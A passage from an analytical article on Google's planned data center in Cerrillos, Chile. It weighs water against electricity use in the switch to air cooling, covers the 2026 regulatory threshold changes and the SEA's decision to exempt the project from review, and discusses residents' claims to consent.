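The evidence from Santiago is weaker. Vallejos Calderón describes families in Quilicura whose well levels fell over a decade until they had to rely on tanker trucks, while a nearby golf course stayed green with water from Sonda's data center. He blames data centers for the shortage but gives no measurements that separate the effect of their pumping from that of the drought or other industries' water use.

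The comparison with residents doesn't show whether the data center would harm Cerrillos's water supply either. Drawing 1.5 billion liters a year might be harmless if the aquifer refills quickly but damaging if it has been losing water for years. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that AI's water use was not a nationwide crisis in the near term but would be "a big problem" in places already short of water. Koomey said that each project needs its own evaluation. The environmental court found that the company and the authorities had not properly evaluated the Cerrillos project.

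Newer Chilean data centers use much less water. Natalia López, who runs the industry association Chile Data Centers, told El Mercurio that none of those installed in the past five years consumes water continuously. Antonia Berríos of the environmental group FIMA also says water cooling is becoming rarer among projects under environmental review. She credits the communities that raised the alarm. Andrés Díaz, an engineer at Diego Portales University, said companies' water figures leave out the water used to generate their electricity, GDA reported.

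## What does the case show about energy and local consent?

Google's new design for Cerrillos would take no groundwater, though it would probably use more electricity than a water-cooled data center of the same size. The water saved on site should far exceed any extra water that power plants use. Residents have gained much less on consent than on water. Chile relaxed its rules in January 2026, and in October the SEA decided that the air-cooled project did not need an environmental review. MOSACAT now objects to the noise, heat, diesel and electricity use, and Google can build without a review of any of them.

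### Water or electricity

Air cooling saves water on site but usually takes more electricity. Fuel-burning power plants often evaporate water for cooling, so part of the water saved in Cerrillos could be lost elsewhere.

No measurement of this trade-off between water and electricity seems to be public for Cerrillos, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so a data center that relies on evaporation loses about 1.5 liters for each kWh its servers use. If air cooling adds 10% to the electricity use, and all the extra power comes from plants that evaporate 2 liters per kWh, the plants lose 0.2 liters for every 1.5 liters saved on site. On these assumptions, air cooling saves water overall unless it adds at least 75% to the electricity use.

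Solar and wind plants lose almost no water. Belaich notes that Chile has unusually plentiful solar energy, but a data center also runs at night, so the water lost in generating its electricity depends on which plants supply the grid at each hour.

This is consistent with the American estimates, in which data centers' indirect water use was about twelve times their direct use, because most of that indirect water goes into generating power for the servers, which need that power whatever cooling system the operator chooses. Only the water used to generate the extra electricity for air cooling offsets the water saved by the switch.

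The best public clue to the size of the Cerrillos project is its planned backup system of 44 diesel generators, which would have a combined capacity of 120.25 megawatts (MW), according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026). Companies usually install more backup than a whole site needs, so the data center will probably draw less than that. *Data centers en Chile* (Montano, 2026) describes projects in the country of up to 100 MW. If Cerrillos drew 120.25 MW all year, it would use about 1.05 billion kWh. If air cooling raised the site's electricity use by 10%, it would account for roughly 100 million kWh of that total.

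The same number can be used to check the old water estimates. Removing 120.25 MW of heat by evaporation alone would take about 50 liters of water per second, or 1.6 billion liters a year. That is less than a third of the permitted 169 liters per second and close to the estimate based on Google's site in Quilicura. The match may be partly coincidence, since the original design could have had a different electrical load, and cooling towers also discharge some water to keep minerals from building up.

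Water cooling and air cooling burden different people. Pumping would have drawn down one aquifer under Santiago, whereas the extra electricity for air cooling comes from a grid that serves most of the country. Google has a point when it says that water cooling saves energy and carbon, but those savings do little for someone whose well water is dropping. A resident of Cerrillos could reasonably prefer air cooling even if it raised emissions elsewhere.

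### Did the referendum change Google's mind?

Rodríguez told TIME that a non-binding local referendum was the turning point in MOSACAT's talks with Google, and Mongabay also credited the vote with the change of cooling system. Neither account appears to give the referendum's date, wording, vote count or turnout, so it is hard to know whether the vote expressed the view of most of the district or of a few hundred committed opponents.

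Rodríguez took part in the talks and is in a good position to know what changed their tone. But Google had other reasons to give way. It asked to drop the water-cooled towers while the lawsuits were still before the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, and an upcoming hearing is an obvious reason to settle. Nearly all the plaintiffs withdrew after the redesign. The referendum may have mattered because lawsuits were also pending, but only people inside Google could say how much each influenced the decision.

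In Uruguay, the researcher and activist Daniel Pena had to sue to obtain the water figures for Google's planned data center in Canelones, whereas MOSACAT had found its figure in a public filing. Pena won in March 2023, and Google later switched that project to air cooling too. According to TIME, Pena said MOSACAT had helped inspire the protests in Uruguay. That is one activist's account, but he was close to the events, and Google had already given way in Cerrillos by the time the Uruguayan court ruled.

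In both countries, the company redesigned the cooling system after residents learned how much water it wanted and made the amount public. Neither group had a veto, but information and bad publicity, with some help from the courts, were enough to change the design.

The Pulitzer Center's *Google's Neighbors* (2026) reports that authorities approved the redesigned Uruguayan project even though its generators emit nitrogen dioxide at 17 times the legal limit and its noise exceeds the legal standard. The investigation also found that existing technology could cut those emissions by 90%, which would still leave them at about 1.7 times the limit. An environmental review therefore doesn't guarantee that a project will meet legal limits, but it does create case files where journalists can find these figures.

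### How Chile changed the rules

Chilean law lists the types of project that need an environmental review, and a regulation sets a threshold for each type. Data centers are not a separate type, so the SEA has to judge each one by its parts, as the law firm Carey explains in *Dirección Ejecutiva del SEA publica criterio de evaluación*. The parts that matter most are the power lines, generators and stored fuel.

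The government changed two of those thresholds in Decree 17, signed by President Boric and dated June 17, 2025. It took effect only after the official gazette published it on January 21, 2026, as Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Aprueba modificación al Decreto Supremo Nº 40, de 2012* (2026). (Lucio Cuenca, who directs the Latin American Observatory of Environmental Conflicts, or OLCA, has dated the change to February. Cuenca may have been thinking of the SEA's guide to data center projects, which the agency adopted on January 20 and announced on February 25 in Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental's *Tiene presente la observancia del Criterio de Evaluación en el SEIA* (2026).)

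| What can require a review | Before the decree | After the decree | The air-cooled Cerrillos project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing flammable substances | 80 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 695.9 tonnes of diesel |
| A power line above 23 kilovolts | Any length | Longer than 2 km | 400 meters |
| Generating electricity | More than 3 MW | More than 3 MW | 120.25 MW, all of it backup |

The new project's 695.9 tonnes of diesel is almost nine times the former limit. Under the old rules, that alone would have sent the project to review.

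The government said it wanted the system to better predict which projects are likely to cause environmental harm. It cited changes in other regulations, advances in technology and its experience reviewing past projects. During drafting, the Ministerio del Medio Ambiente (2025) justified the 1,000-tonne limit as consistent with the health ministry's rules on storing dangerous substances. After a public consultation, which the ministry extended, a council of ministers unanimously approved the proposal in June 2025.

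According to the law firm Guerrero's *Modificación al Reglamento del SEIA* (2026), the change to the rules on power lines was among the most debated during the consultation because it could leave harm in environmentally sensitive places undetected. Guerrero still considered the change favorable to data centers because developers would have certainty earlier.

Opponents go further and argue that the government tailored the rules to the industry. *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026) quotes their argument that the decree kept the same thresholds for producing or disposing of dangerous substances but raised the storage thresholds by a factor of 12 to 83. Data centers store fuel but don't produce it. The multiples are correct, since the limit for toxic substances rose from 30 to 2,500 tonnes and the limit for explosives from 2.5 to 30 tonnes.

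That pattern suggests a favor to data centers, but the decree also loosened rules for seaweed and shellfish farming, sewage plants, waste treatment and the reprocessing of mine tailings. Roa Núñez is wrong to write that it changed only the two rules that had sent data centers to review. Because the decree covers so many industries, it is at least as likely to have been a general effort to send fewer projects to review, though data centers benefit either way.

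The rules would also have helped the original project, since its 871 tonnes of diesel would have fallen under the new limit. Its groundwater pumping was not the reason it had to enter the review system in 2019. So unless it crossed some other threshold, a water-cooled data center with a short enough power line might now avoid review too, which seems strange in a country with a long drought.

### Google returns to Cerrillos

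Google revived the project in June 2026. Its subsidiary, Dataluna, asked the SEA to confirm through a *consulta de pertinencia* that the project could stay out of the system, rather than filing a new declaration. The site is still 23 hectares and the investment is still $200 million, but the plan now has 63 air-cooling units that use no water. Google would build the project in four phases.

On August 20, OLCA, MOSACAT and several other signatories, including university centers in Britain and the United States, wrote to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asking it to make Chile explain the new rules. They relied on article 41 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which lets the commission request information from governments. Such a request is a much smaller step than bringing a case.

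Their main complaint was that a project whose permit a court had partly annulled could now go ahead without an assessment or participation by the community that had fought it. They also objected to the procedure. The SEA decides a *consulta* using only what the company submits and notifies only the company, and nobody else has standing to challenge the result.

Some of the signatories' claims go too far. They wrote that no public body would examine the project's water, energy, air or cumulative effects, but the health ministry's rules on storing fuel still apply. They also cited the environmental court's finding that an earlier *consulta* was insufficient, but that finding was about whether the SEA's 2022 reply had amended the old permit. Google has since given up that permit, so the ruling does not settle whether it can use the same procedure for a new project.

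In September, OLCA and MOSACAT took their objections to the SEA, BioBioChile reported. According to El Ciudadano's *OLCA und Mosacat fordern Umweltbewertung für Googles geplantes Rechenzentrum in Cerrillos* (2026), the groups argued that Google should not be able to present the project as new when the company, the land and the investment were the same. They asked the agency not to exempt the project from review and public participation.

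The SEA ruled for Google on October 16. It found that the fuel and the power line were below the new limits. The generators' combined capacity is 40 times the 3 MW at which a power station needs a review, but the SEA reasoned that they would run only as backup, while the grid supplied the site's normal power.

The SEA's position on the fuel and the power line is strong, because the law requires a review only for listed projects and a troubled history does not put a project on the list. Its reasoning on the generators is more open to doubt. It makes sense to treat backup generators differently from a power station that runs all year, since they run only during blackouts and tests and pollute far less. But according to Carey's summary, the SEA's own guide names backup generators above 3 MW among the features that could justify a review. JDF's *New SEA Guideline*, another law firm's summary,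 says this depends on the design. Still, 120 MW of diesel generators is so far above 3 MW that excluding them would seem to exclude almost any backup system.

The Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (SEA) said in *Criterio de Evaluación en el SEIA* (2026) that the guide would help the public understand data centers and make it clearer to developers when they need a review. The guide has probably given more certainty to developers than to residents.

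Politics has also moved in the industry's favor, and the change is hard to blame on one side of Chilean politics. Boric's government wrote the new thresholds. By the time of the SEA's decision, Chile had a new president, José Antonio Kast, who had promised to cut red tape, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Chile data center moves ahead after residents lose environmental challenge* (2026).

### Was water the whole objection?

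The end of the groundwater pumping seems to have settled the matter for many of the people who sued. The municipality gave it as the reason for withdrawing. Google can fairly say that it removed the feature that had caused the dispute and drawn the court's criticism. After the 2024 ruling, the company told La Tercera (2024) that it would keep working with the authorities' requirements and that sustainability was "at the center of everything we do".

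But the agreement did not last. La Batalla reported that the mayor also opposed the air-cooled version. In November 2026, Jorge López of MOSACAT told the environment committee of Santiago's regional council that the data center's noise, heat, and use of water and electricity would seriously affect nearby communities. He asked the regional government to pay for an independent study of the project's main effects, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026).

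The activists had other concerns from the start, but they deliberately focused on water and talked about the rest less. Water consumption was the complaint that won them public support, and the new plan almost eliminates it on site, so a skeptic could say, with some justification, that they are now changing their demands.

Some of the current objections also follow from the new design. Evaporative cooling carries much of the heat away in water vapor, whereas air coolers blow it out as hot air. At 120.25 MW, the heat would average about 520 watts per square meter of the site, more than twice Santiago's average sunlight over a typical year. That is an upper limit, and the heat would thin out quickly with distance, so the figure is a poor guide to temperatures a few streets away. The 63 cooling units could plausibly cause a noise problem too, depending on the equipment, the barriers and how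 close people live.

The organizations warn that the diesel poses a different kind of risk to water, because a leak could contaminate the aquifer. Google would keep about 814,000 liters on the site, enough to run every generator at full power for roughly a day. Good tanks can make a serious leak very unlikely, but neighbors can't judge that from the amount of diesel alone. The original plan involved even more diesel, so this risk is not new.

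Removing the wells therefore addresses the residents' strongest objection, which was the only one that succeeded in court, but not their complaint that the company and the authorities decided the matter without them.

### Should consent depend on the size of the impact?

Neither the old rules nor the new ones gave residents a right to refuse. An environmental review can include public participation, but the residents of Cerrillos did not get it in 2019. The review did give them a long filing full of numbers and a permit they could challenge. A *consulta* provides less information and less to challenge, though this one did reveal the number of generators and the amount of diesel.

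There is a good case for making scrutiny depend on size. Every building imposes something on its neighbors, and if a district could veto all of them, very little would get built, even things that other people need. If a data center takes no water and makes no more noise than a warehouse, it is hard to justify giving its neighbors more power over it than over the warehouse.

But the size of the impact has to be known before anyone can decide how much say the neighbors should get. Chile's thresholds are an easy way to guess at it, but they are poorly suited to data centers. The length of a power line doesn't indicate how much electricity it carries, and a tonnage of diesel is a poor guide to heat, noise or demand on the grid. A project can fall below every threshold and still be one of the largest users of electricity in its district.

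Thresholds also miss effects that add up across projects. Belaich counts 36 data centers operating in Chile and another 34 planned, mostly on the outskirts of Santiago. Cuenca argued before the regional council that their combined heat is a problem for the whole metropolitan region, but applying a rule to one site at a time will never test that claim. The largest data centers can still cross a threshold, so Cuenca exaggerated in saying that the new rules put data centers outside the system. But companies can now plan around the limits by building near a substation, as Google has done in Cerrillos.

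In November 2026, the municipality of Puente Alto, in the southeast of the capital, asked the SEA whether a data center planned for its Bajos de Mena area would be reviewed. Its mayor, Matías Toledo, did not want a repeat of Cerrillos, according to CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos*.

The independent study that MOSACAT wants would be a sensible compromise. It would not give residents a veto, and it would strengthen Google's case if the effects proved small. It would be more useful before construction, when Google could still move a generator or choose a quieter fan.
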